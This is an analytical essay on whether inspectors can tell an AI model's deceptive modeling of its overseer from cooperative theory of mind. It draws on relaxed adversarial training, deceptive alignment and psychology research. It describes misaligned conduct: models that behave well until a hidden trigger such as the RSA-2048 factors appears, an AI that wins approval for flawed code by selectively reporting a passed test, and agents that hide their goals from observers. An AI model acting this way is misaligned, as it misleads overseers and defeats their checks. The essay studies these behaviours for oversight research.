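# Telling Deceptive Modeling of an Overseer from Cooperative Theory of Mind

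## Why inspectors of AI models need the distinction

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and to predict what they will do. People use it when they teach, comfort, bargain and lie. AI safety researchers would like to look inside a model and confirm that it does not deceive its overseer, the person or system that judges the model's work and can correct, retrain or stop it. Deception here means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Suppose an inspector finds that, before answering a question, the model predicts what the overseer will believe after each answer it could give. The inspector has learned very little about whether the model is deceptive, because almost anyone who explains things well needs such predictions, just as a deceiver does.

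Consider a tutor whose pupil has added 1/2 and 1/3 and written 2/5. The tutor guesses that the pupil adds the tops and then the bottoms, and looks for an example that will shake the rule. Adding 1/2 and 1/2 works well, because the pupil's rule gives 2/4, and the pupil already knows that two halves make more than a half. To pick that example over a dozen others, the tutor has to predict what the pupil will think on seeing it. Research on Chinese children who teach their siblings fits this. *The influence of children’s theory of mind and sibling relationship quality* found that young instructors with higher theory-of-mind scores gave more positive feedback and used more of what researchers class as cognitive teaching strategies, in both mathematical and language tasks. (That is a correlation, but it runs in the expected direction.)

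A tactful colleague makes similar predictions to avoid hurting people's feelings. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) describes a woman who dislikes Lebanese food and whose friend asks whether she likes it. "Excellent" would misinform him and "terrible" might hurt him, so she says "not bad". Tact is the least clear-cut of these examples, since polite speech is "sometimes even outright false" (*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*). A scientist presenting data also has to predict how the audience will interpret it. If listeners are likely to mistake a correlation for a cause, the scientist shows them the control experiment first. A dishonest scientist could use the same prediction to decide which failed run to leave out.

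An observation favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis. If, to use invented numbers, 99 percent of deceptive models and 95 percent of helpful ones predict their overseer's beliefs, then finding such predictions in a model multiplies the odds that it is deceptive by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Failing to find them would be more informative, since it would cut the odds to a fifth of what they were, although a system can also mislead people without predicting anyone's beliefs.

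### The false-belief test

Psychologists' standard demonstration of theory of mind is the false-belief test, best known in its Sally–Anne version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move, but most children under four say the box, where the marble really is. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish Sally's belief from their own. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. The timing of that change affects their friendships and how they persuade others and lie.

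The original experiment, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, included both informing and deceiving. In their stories, a character puts an object in one place, and someone moves it while the character is away. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces the results. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the old place, where the character still believed the object was, in both stories, against 57 percent of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86 percent of the 6- to 9-year-olds. The character then intended either to tell a friend truthfully where the object was or to deceive a rival about it. Children who had tracked the false belief got this part right 85 percent of the time. They expected the character to send the friend to the old place, which was empty, and the rival to the new place, where the object actually was. To predict where the character would point, the children had to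 know both what he believed and what he was trying to do.

The basic test requires only a prediction of someone else's belief. A speaker choosing words also needs a listener model, which is an internal prediction of how a listener's beliefs will change after each thing the speaker might say or do. A listener is anyone whose beliefs the speaker's words or actions may change, so an overseer is one kind of listener. The speaker's objective is the result it selects its actions to achieve, and two speakers with identical listener models can have opposite objectives.

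*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that successful cooperation and communication with humans generally require theory of mind, and that manipulation and deception require it too. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who were better liars also did better on stories that call for theory of mind. Large language models now routinely pass the classic false-belief tests, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the scores.

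### Training a model against an inspector

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019), a proposal for training AI systems that develops earlier ideas of Paul Christiano's, gives a concrete example of choosing what an inspector should look for. It addresses the risk that a model performs well throughout training and then does something disastrous on some later input. Christiano suggested choosing a property called acceptability and enforcing it separately from good performance. The property must be chosen so that developers can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and scores well on average, and so that requiring acceptable behavior doesn't make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest. Hubinger's candidates for an acceptability criterion include non-deception, corrigibility (roughly, openness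 to human correction) and myopia, a disregard for long-term consequences that might serve as a substitute for non-deception.

Why not simply test the model and see whether it deceives anyone? Even for a model with no hidden plan, testing gives a weaker guarantee than one might think. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with some fixed but unknown probability at each step, and suppose that before any testing every value of that probability seems equally likely. After *m* clean steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable act during *n* steps of use is

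*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

With a million clean steps in training and a million steps in use, that comes to about one half. To get a small number, developers must keep use much shorter than testing, which is seldom practical. The calculation also assumes that the steps in use are just like those in training.

A deceptive model breaks that assumption on purpose. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) describes an AI with goals its designers did not intend, which behaves as they want when it perceives that oversight is high and differently when it perceives that oversight is low. We would expect both such a model and an honest one to behave well in tests. A deceptive model could use a trigger as simple as the date to decide when to misbehave. In Hubinger's more extreme example, a model could behave well on every input except one that contains the factors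 of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when he wrote. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but a tester would have to find them to trigger the bad behavior.

Ordinary adversarial training, in which a second system hunts for inputs that make the model misbehave, fails against such triggers because the hunter cannot construct the input. The "relaxed" version lets the hunter describe a situation instead of producing it: "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" will do. The overseer then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

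P(the description fits an input in real use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits).

The largest product the hunter can find serves as an estimate of the danger, and training penalizes the model for it. The overseer can make such estimates through amplification, in which a human judges the model with that same model's help.

Nobody can run the model on a situation that exists only as a description, so the overseer has to predict what the model would do from its internals. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) asked for a property that is easy to reach in training and easy for the overseer to verify. An inspector can verify a behavioral property only by testing every input, but can verify a mechanistic property, a fact about how the model works, by examining the model. "Never deceives" is a behavioral property, so the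 inspector needs an account of what deception looks like inside the model, and it is tempting to include a listener model in that account.

### World model, search and objective

Hubinger sketched a way of reading a model that would make this a mistake. The hope is to separate the model into a world model (what it represents about how things are and what leads to what), a search procedure that compares possible actions, and an objective that ranks the results. Designers would build a separate compartment for each part. Inspectors would check that the world model sits entirely in its own compartment, and training would reward the model for being easy to inspect in this way. If all that worked, the overseer could read the objective directly and judge whether it was good. The overseer would only need to confirm that the world model and the search procedure are value-neutral, meaning that they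 would serve one set of goals about as well as another.

In this picture, the listener model belongs to the world model, because what the overseer will believe after reading an answer is a fact about the world, like how a bridge will behave under a load. A deceptive aim would belong to the objective. The tutor and the swindler could have the same first two parts, so an inspector who finds a listener model still needs to examine the objective to tell them apart.

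One of Hubinger's hard cases is a model that contains a copy of the overseer's standard of acceptability and consults it before acting. The model could be doing this out of conscientiousness, or it could be using the copy to break the rules only when it predicts that the overseer will see nothing wrong. In both cases the inspector finds an accurate prediction of the overseer's verdict, and can distinguish them only by how the model uses that prediction.

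Hubinger made the three-way split conditional on the conjecture that the most competitive models will be highly coherent optimizers, meaning systems that search consistently for actions that serve a stable objective. If the conjecture is false, there may be no single objective for an inspector to read. For that case, he suggested training a model that consists only of a world model, with no search or objective, and letting a human use its predictions to decide what to do. Such a system could have a very good model of its listener without having any aim of its own, deceptive or otherwise, but Hubinger doubted that it could compete with other systems.

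The evidence so far gives the conjecture mixed support at best. Apollo Research acknowledged that a model may have no single coherent goal, only a collection of preferences that different contexts activate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested a related idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by giving models the same problems repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They split the errors into bias, a consistent lean toward the same wrong result, and variance, the scatter between attempts, and they measured incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions, across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more coherently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and those results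 were quite noisy.

These results make it less likely that an inspector of similar models will find a single objective behind every failure, but they do not refute the split. Hägele and colleagues measured the results of errors rather than the models' internal structure, and the frontier models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) date from 2025 and are well behind today's. Their method would also have no errors to analyze in a model that deceives its overseer by performing perfectly under test. The split is probably best treated as an idealization. It shows where the difference between a teacher and a deceiver ought to lie, but an inspector may not be able to find it there.

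### Two ways for a criterion to fail

An acceptability criterion can wrongly reject a helpful model or accept a deceptive one, and each error violates one of Christiano's conditions. If deceptive models can meet the criterion, developers have no reason to be happy with a model that always meets it. If helpful models cannot meet it, the criterion makes ordinary work much harder, because a model explains, advises and reports better when it has some idea of how the listener will interpret what it says.

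A rule against modeling listeners would catch most deceivers, but also every good tutor. If the rule prohibited only false statements, it would spare the tutor but miss a scientist who misleads an audience with carefully chosen true results. Mistakes matter more in relaxed adversarial training than in a one-off inspection, because the overseer's verdict feeds back into the model. A false alarm would train away a useful ability, or perhaps train the model to keep the ability where inspectors do not look.

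Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, identified much the same need in everyday use. A chatbot that estimates what a user already knows can pitch an explanation at the right level or skip what the user doesn't need repeated. It can also mislead that user more effectively, and the user may be unable to tell what it left out. Street called for a framework to classify when such adaptation is helpful and when it is harmful. An inspector needs a criterion that separates the two with few errors in either direction. The four main candidates are whether the model aims to create false beliefs, whether it optimizes beliefs instead of outcomes, whether it tries to influence the overseer at all, and whether its plan relies on something the listener does not know.

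## The reasoning that teaching and deceiving share

A speaker can use a listener model to decide what to say by going through its options one at a time. For each message it could send, it predicts what the listener will believe afterwards and gives that belief a score. Then it sends the message with the highest score. Write *b*(*m*) for the belief that the speaker expects message *m* to produce, *w* for what the speaker knows about the world, and *S* for the scoring rule. The speaker picks the *m* that maximizes

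*S*(*b*(*m*), *w*).

A teacher scores each message by the probability the listener will then assign to the truth, while a liar scores it by the probability the listener will assign to a chosen falsehood. A salesman may care only whether the customer becomes confident enough to buy, so his score doesn't depend on the truth. The woman who calls Lebanese food "not bad" combines two scores, one for informing her friend and one for sparing his feelings. All four can consider the same messages and make the same predictions about what the listener will believe after each one.

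Predicting what a listener will make of a sentence is usually much harder than scoring the prediction. The speaker has to know the language, what the listener already knows and how the listener reasons, while the score may be a single comparison. A system that teaches and one that deceives could therefore be almost identical, with a small, easily overlooked difference in how they score their predictions.

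### The test-report example

An AI has written a program, and its overseer must approve or reject it. Before seeing any evidence, the overseer gives the program a 0.3 chance of being flawed, and will approve it only if that chance falls below 0.2. There are two tests, one thorough and one easy. Every sound program passes both. Every flawed program fails the thorough test, but half of them pass the easy one. The AI has run both tests and can show the overseer one result. The program passed the easy test but failed the thorough one, so the AI knows it is flawed.

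A trusting overseer takes a report at face value and does not wonder why the AI chose it. If the AI shows the failed thorough test, the overseer becomes certain of the flaw and rejects the program. If the AI shows only the passed easy test, Bayes' rule gives

P(flawed | passed easy test) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18.

That is just under 0.2, so the overseer approves a flawed program on the strength of a true report.

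One AI scores reports by how well they inform the overseer, and another scores them by whether they win approval. The informing score below is the probability the overseer assigns to the truth. The approval score is 1 if the overseer approves and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Report shown | Overseer's chance of a flaw | Informing score | Approval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Failed thorough test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
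| Flawed | Passed easy test | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Sound | Passed thorough test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Passed easy test | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 |

Both systems calculate the same middle column, but they choose opposite reports when the program is flawed. When the program is sound, the informing AI shows the thorough test, while the approval-seeking AI has no reason to prefer either report. If the approval-seeking AI cares even slightly about its margin of safety, it will also show the thorough test, and an observer won't be able to tell the two systems apart by their behavior.

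The systems also act alike when a flawed program fails both tests, since either report then reveals the flaw. If the overseer's 0.3 is accurate, the systems act differently only on the 15 percent of programs that are flawed and pass the easy test. An overseer with no other way to find flaws would not know which programs those were.

### What a wary overseer infers

A more careful overseer would ask why the AI showed the easy test. An AI with a sound program and both results in hand could have shown a pass on the thorough test, which would have settled the matter. Let *q* be the probability that an AI with a sound program shows only the easy result, and suppose that an AI with a flawed program shows an easy pass whenever it has one. The overseer's calculation becomes

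P(flawed | AI shows easy pass) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7*q*).

When *q* is 1, this gives the trusting overseer's 0.18. When *q* is one half, it gives 0.3, so the overseer has learned nothing from the report. When *q* is 0, the overseer is certain of a flaw. The overseer should approve only if *q* is above 6/7.

*q* can be high for an innocent reason, such as a thorough test being so expensive that developers seldom run it. Suppose an AI with a sound program always shows a thorough pass when it has one. Then 1 − *q* is the chance that the AI has a thorough result. An overseer who puts that chance above one in seven should reject a program that comes with only an easy pass.

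Wariness protects the overseer here, but it also means that every speaker needs a better listener model. An approval-seeking AI must now predict what the overseer will read into its choice of report. So must an honest AI that has only the easy result, because the overseer will suspect it of hiding the other one. It might do well to send the log that shows nobody ran the thorough test. (Economists' models of Bayesian persuasion treat the related case of a sender who chooses the test before knowing the result.)

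### Teaching by choosing examples

Psychologists have a model of teaching with exactly this structure. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, considered a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis *h* and conveys it by choosing examples *d*. The teacher chooses each possible set of examples with a probability that depends on what the learner would conclude from it:

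P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows the teacher comes to pick only the best. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

The learner in turn knows that the examples come from someone trying to help, and takes this into account:

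P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*),

where P(*h*) is what the learner believed beforehand. Each formula contains the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, let the teacher adjust to that learner, let the learner adjust to the new teacher, and continue until nothing changes.

To test the model, Shafto and colleagues had people play a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, so that a learner can guess where it is. The model predicts that a teacher who marks two inside points will put them in opposite corners, and that teachers will put outside points close to the rectangle's edge. The 18 students who played the teacher did this, with 87 percent of their inside points in the corners and 97 percent of their outside points in the band nearest the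 rectangle, after adjusting for area. Learners who saw two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners if they believed a teacher had chosen them, but not if they had picked the points themselves.

A deceiver can use this teacher's formula with only one change, a false hypothesis in place of the correct one. Suppose the rectangle is large and the deceiver wants the learner to think it is small. The deceiver can show two points close together near the middle. Both really are inside the rectangle, but a learner who expects a helpful teacher to mark the corners will draw a small rectangle around them. The learner's trust makes the deception work better, because someone who thought the points were random would have less reason to draw such a tight rectangle.

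An experiment with line lengths supports that last step, although it involved no deception by example. Shafto and colleagues asked 28 people to choose three lines to teach someone the range of lengths in a collection. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, whereas random draws would mostly have been medium. The researchers then showed three lines to each of 84 learners and told them, sometimes falsely, that a teacher had selected the lines or that they were a random sample. Learners who saw random lines but believed a teacher had selected them drew the narrowest conclusions, because they took the gaps in the evidence to be deliberate.

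Shafto and colleagues pointed out that a learner could also estimate α from the examples, and so judge whether the teacher is being helpful. The wary overseer's question is similar. They did not test this idea, and their participants never met a partner; they only read in the instructions that the examples came from a teacher who wanted to help.

The formulas describe which examples people choose but don't explain how people choose them. Shafto and colleagues stressed that people could make these choices without explicitly reasoning about what the other person thinks. People who played the teacher first matched the formulas' predictions better when they later played the learner. In the rectangle game, they showed all three predicted effects, while other learners showed two. They may have remembered which examples they had used as teachers rather than doing the calculation. If a language model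 did something similar, someone inspecting it might find useful habits instead of the listener model that the theory suggests.

In *Controlling the message*, Rhodes, Bonawitz and colleagues (2015) showed 64 preschoolers, aged about four to six, that certain blocks made a toy spin. Half of the children then had to teach a puppet how the toy worked, and the other half had to trick it. Each child chose two blocks to show the puppet from the same set of four, which were red or yellow and square or round. Of the 32 teachers, 20 chose the pair that best conveyed the true rule, and 18 of the 32 deceivers chose the pair that best conveyed the false one.

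One of the tricks closely resembles the test-report example. When every block worked and the child had to convince Daisy that only red ones did, the best choice was to show her the two red blocks. Both would make the toy spin, and the child would mislead Daisy by leaving out the yellow ones. Children reliably chose this pair, which they would have picked one time in six by chance. They did no better than chance when only red blocks worked and they had to convince Daisy that all the blocks did, which would have required showing her a block that did not work.

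Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged that the children may have succeeded for a simpler reason. The words "only red blocks" may have directed them to the red blocks without their thinking about Daisy. The researchers did not measure theory of mind. They did ask half the children what Daisy would now think, and 12 of the 16 deceivers in that group expected her to make mistakes, compared with 4 of the 16 teachers. But children who answered this question correctly were no more likely than the others to have chosen the best blocks.

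### Revealing or hiding a goal

Actions can serve as messages too, since people who watch an agent move draw conclusions about where it is going. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, reduced the difference between helping and thwarting an observer to the sign of one number. Their agent, Alice, knows which of two goals carries a reward. A second agent, Bob, doesn't know and has to work it out by watching her. Alice learns by trial and error to maximize

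expected reward + β × *I*(action; goal | state).

The second term is the mutual information between Alice's action and her goal, given her position. It measures how much her next move reveals about her goal. Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If Alice always goes left from some square when her goal is the left one, and always goes right otherwise, a single move reveals one bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If she goes up in both cases, the move reveals nothing. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing her goal, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it.

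The first game takes place on a 5-by-5 grid with the goals in the top two corners. With β at 0.025, Alice moves sideways toward her goal from the first step. With β at −0.025, she goes straight up until she has to turn. Both routes are as short as possible, so hiding her goal doesn't lengthen her path. Strouse and colleagues trained Alice alone, froze her behavior and then trained Bobs to race her. They trained five Alices of each type and ten Bobs for each Alice, and kept the best Bob. Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to share it.

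In the second game, Alice must pick up a key before she can open a door. Each of her ordinary keys opens only one door, so Bob can tell from her choice which door to head for. A master key opens both doors and so hides her choice, but it lies on a longer route. Alices with a β of zero or 0.25 never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied them almost every time. With β at −0.25, Alice learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bobs trained against these Alices beat or tied them much less than half the time.

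Alice never met Bob during training, and neither she nor the training procedure had any model of him. The information term depends only on Alice's behavior, because it compares what she does under one goal with what she does on average across goals. An agent can therefore learn to hide its goal from others without predicting anyone's beliefs. An inspector would not find β inside the trained Alice, because in the grid game she consists of a table of action probabilities and a table of expected rewards. The sign the researchers chose for β shows only in which moves she makes.

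An agent that works this way hides its goal from everyone who can see it, including friends. It can keep Bob ignorant, but it cannot lead him to a particular wrong answer. The working definition of deception requires a false belief, so Alice may hide her goal without deceiving anyone. To give a particular observer a particular false belief, an agent generally needs some representation of what that observer will conclude.

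### Planning with the observer in view

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, built a planner that represents what an observer would believe about an agent's goal. The observer knows the list of goals the agent might have and receives partial information about each action, for instance that a gripper is holding something but not what. At each step, the planner tracks every situation the observer would still think possible. If the observer is an adversary, the planner looks for an obfuscating plan, which achieves the true goal while leaving at least *k* goals possible in the observer's mind. If the observer is a teammate, it looks for a legible plan, which leaves at most *j* goals possible. The planner uses the same search procedure and calculates the observer's beliefs the same way in both cases, changing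 only the test for an acceptable plan and the rule of thumb that guides the search.

The researchers demonstrated both kinds of plan on a robot that had to put sugar into a cup while a person tried to tell whether it was adding sugar or salt. In the legible plan, the robot asks the person to pass the sugar and then uses it. In the obfuscating plan, it distracts the person by asking them to stir, and it takes the sugar from an unlabeled container.

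Kulkarni and colleagues found no consistent difference in computation between hiding a goal and making it clear. If hiding consistently took more, inspectors would have something to measure. On a set of block-stacking problems, the planner needed an average of 32 seconds for an obfuscating plan and 204 for a legible one. On a set of storage problems, it needed 38 seconds for an obfuscating plan and 14 for a legible one. The comparison is rough because the numbers of goals the planner had to keep open or rule out were not matched. The obfuscating plans tended to be longer because they contained time-wasting actions, but Strouse and colleagues' grid game shows that an agent can sometimes hide its goal without such actions.

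A single plan can also be clear to one observer and obscure to another. In an example from Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, a truck must deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package comes from, and an adversary cannot. There are six possible pairs. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend can narrow these down only to four. If it loads both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair it is carrying, and the adversary still has all six to consider. The researchers score a plan by

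(goals the adversary thinks possible − goals the friend thinks possible) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of candidate goals. Loading both packages from factory A gets the maximum, (6 − 1)/5 = 1, and loading one from each gets (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. Harder problems left less room for this. On three standard planning benchmarks the average scores were between 0.24 and 0.36.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, extended the idea to several observers, each with a weight from −1 for an adversary to +1 for a friend. A path's legibility to an observer is the average probability the observer assigns to the robot's true destination along the way, with early moments counting for more. Illegibility is the same average with 1 − *p* in place of each probability *p*. The robot tries to be legible to observers with positive weights and illegible to those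 with negative ones. With an adversary, it can either stay out of sight or head for a decoy and turn late. The decoy strategy goes further than hiding because it aims to create a specific false belief.

In one simulation, a friend and an adversary had partly overlapping views. A straight path scored 0.438 for legibility to each of them. The decoy strategy raised the friend's score to 0.539 and lowered the adversary's to 0.294, while the avoidance strategy scored 0.540 for the friend and 0 for the adversary. When a mild adversary could see everything the friend could, the robot's path was less legible to the friend than a straight path would have been (0.390 against 0.431). These observers were formulas that expect a robot to take efficient routes, and their fields of view were fixed and known. Real people may be harder to influence.

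Such a system poses a problem for an inspector because it uses the same machinery to inform some listeners and mislead others at the same time. The inspector would need to know how it weights each listener, and someone it treats as a friend would see only its informative behavior.

### Evidence from children

If teaching and deceiving draw on one ability, then improving that ability should make people better at both. The strongest evidence concerns lying. Theory of mind and lying both emerge on their own as children grow, and many things influence both, so a correlation between them does not show that one causes the other (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015). To test for causation, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues took 3-year-olds who had been unable to lie and randomly assigned them to training about mental states or to control training about physical concepts (*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes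 Honest Young Children to Lie*, 2015).

Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) describe the test as a game of hide-and-seek in which children could fool an experimenter about the location of a sticker for their own gain. After the training about mental states, the children began to deceive consistently, and they still did so more than a month later. Children in the control group were significantly less inclined to lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* quotes the researchers' argument that the children could not simply have memorized their lessons, since they applied them to a social problem and continued to do so.

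Presumably these children already wanted the sticker before the training, which gave them a way to get it. The result fits the idea that modeling a listener provides an ability, while the aim comes from something else. However, the result comes from a single task that rewarded lying.

Later work makes it less clear which abilities matter for lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children lied more later if they had better inhibitory control, or if they better understood that people want different things or that people know only what they have had access to. Understanding of false beliefs, the part of theory of mind that the Sally–Anne test measures, did not predict later lying.

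The evidence is weaker for teaching, because the study of Chinese siblings was only correlational. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, a review, describes a change with age that fits that study's result. When 3-year-olds are asked whether a classmate has learned a game, they tend to say yes on the grounds that they taught it. Children aged 4 and 5 look at how well the classmate plays, and can infer from mistakes what the classmate has not understood. Most children begin to pass false-belief tests at this age, but many of their other abilities are improving at the same time.

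Studies have also linked theory of mind in children to both kindness and selfishness. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 109 children aged 3 to 5, those who lied to win benefits for someone else tended to be better at understanding false beliefs. *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing* (Cowell, Samek and colleagues, 2015) found that, among 98 preschoolers, those with a better understanding of false beliefs shared less. Both results are correlations, and together they give little reason to treat theory of mind as a sign of good or bad intentions.

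### Evidence from brain imaging

Inspectors of AI models would like to find internal activity that occurs in deception but not in cooperation, and neuroscientists have looked for something similar in people. In *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network*, Lissek, Peters and colleagues (2008) scanned 13 healthy volunteers while they looked at cartoon stories and thought about what the characters intended and expected. The stories showed two characters cooperating, one deceiving another, or two cooperating to deceive a third. For comparison, the volunteers also answered questions about physical features of the same cartoons, shown in jumbled order.

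In a study by Lissek and colleagues, watching people cooperate and watching them deceive both activated the temporoparietal junction on each side of the brain, a region that many studies link to reasoning about beliefs, as well as parietal and cingulate areas. Deception also activated orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal areas. The overlap is consistent with a shared listener model, but the extra activity does not establish a separate mark of deception, because the volunteers had no deceptive aim of their own. Lissek and colleagues attributed the extra prefrontal activity to the mismatch between what one character intends and what another expects, which an honest person also has to represent to notice that a friend is about to be cheated. The sample was also small, and the statistical threshold (p < 0.02 at each point, in clusters of at least 15) was lenient for a comparison across so many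 points in the brain.

In *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020), participants played a game in which they themselves could mislead an opponent, either with a false message or with a true one that they expected the opponent to disbelieve. Both kinds of deception went with more activity than plain truth-telling in the temporoparietal junction and in other areas that researchers associate with theory of mind. But in Lissek and colleagues' cartoons, cooperation tended to activate the temporoparietal junction more strongly than deception did. The comparison conditions may explain the difference, since telling an opponent the truth requires little thought about what the opponent believes, while following a cooperative plan between two people requires a good deal. If so, activity in this region tracks how much someone is reasoning about another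 mind, and a careful teacher could show as much of it as a liar.

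## Aiming at false beliefs

Most people would tell a tutor from a swindler by whether the speaker wants the listener to believe something true or something false. An inspector who judged a system by this test could ignore its model of the listener and check only which of the predicted beliefs the system favors.

A rule against aiming at false beliefs is better than a ban on false statements, because it also covers people who mislead with true statements. But it isn't obvious what counts as aiming, or when a listener who is only fairly sure of something has a false belief.

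### Does deception require an intention?

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon argues in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) that this is too broad, since a white object that looks red in a certain light would then deceive people, as would a speaker who misleads someone by mistake. In one of his examples, Steffi tells Paul about a Friday talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. In another, she tells him there is no talk on Friday because she mistakenly believes there isn't one.

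Philosophers disagree about whether Steffi deceives Paul. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, among others, hold that people can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and others hold that deception is always intentional, and that Steffi only misleads him. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief while knowing or believing that it is false. The deceiver also has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

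Some AI researchers have dropped intention from the definition of deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count a model's outputs as deceptive if they systematically create or maintain false beliefs. Their example is a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The user would read the same sentence whether the model lacks information, has seen mixed evidence but learned in training that agreeing with users is rewarded, or has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

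An overseer who only wants to know whether a model's answers are safe to rely on might well prefer this definition, because applying it doesn't require knowing the model's aims. But it can't separate deceivers from cooperators. A sincere tutor who has learned a wrong date and repeats it to every pupil would count as a deceiver. Shi and colleagues deal with this by dividing deception into a "behavioral" kind, which is a side effect of training, and a "strategic" kind, in which the speaker has an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. Telling the two kinds apart still requires knowing the speaker's aim.

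Philosophers also disagree about what a deceiver must believe. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson would say that Michael deceived her even though he did not believe he was telling her something false, because he caused a false belief that he did not hold himself. The working definition of deception follows Carson. Mahon describes other philosophers who would also count causing someone to keep a false belief they would otherwise have lost. A more contentious proposal is to include hiding part of a newspaper so that someone never learns of an earthquake. Critics reply that this leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken.

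### The war game

A program can check for an intention only if someone has defined what to look for. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives definitions of belief, intention and deception that refer only to behavior. It uses causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and who sees what.

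In their war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the signaller knows which it is. It defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this, then attacks or holds back. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent holds back. It also gains 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The opponent gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one.

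Let the opponent attack only when it sees a retreat. A signaller that always defends never suffers an attack, so on average it gets

2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

An honest signaller defends when strong and retreats when weak. The retreat brings on an attack and leaves it with only 1, so on average it gets

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

Always defending is therefore better. The opponent can do no better than hold back, because a signaller that always defends reveals nothing about its type, and holding back is the right choice nine times in ten.

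In a causal game, a player believes a statement if it acts as it would after seeing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back. The opponent would also hold back if it saw that the signaller was strong, but would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. By this definition, it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

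Intention depends on why a player chose one strategy over another. If the opponent were certain to hold back anyway, honesty would yield 3 every time, against 2.9 for always defending, and the signaller would switch to honesty. The signaller therefore defends when weak only to prevent the attack, which means that it intends to prevent it.

A signaller deceives its opponent about a statement if it intentionally causes the opponent's decision, the opponent falsely believes the statement, and the signaller does not believe it. The weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions for the statement that it is strong. (Sahbane and colleagues write in their example that the signaller does not believe it is weak, but their definition requires that it does not believe it is strong.) They then trained agents on the game, with and without measures to prevent deception.

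The behavioral definition of belief has some odd results here. The signaller has seen its own type, but because it defends whether it is weak or strong, it doesn't count as believing that it is either. The opponent gives the signaller a 0.9 chance of being strong both before the game and after seeing it defend, which is the right estimate for a signaller that always defends. A philosopher who distinguishes ignorance from error might say that the weak signaller has kept its opponent ignorant of its type without giving it a false belief.

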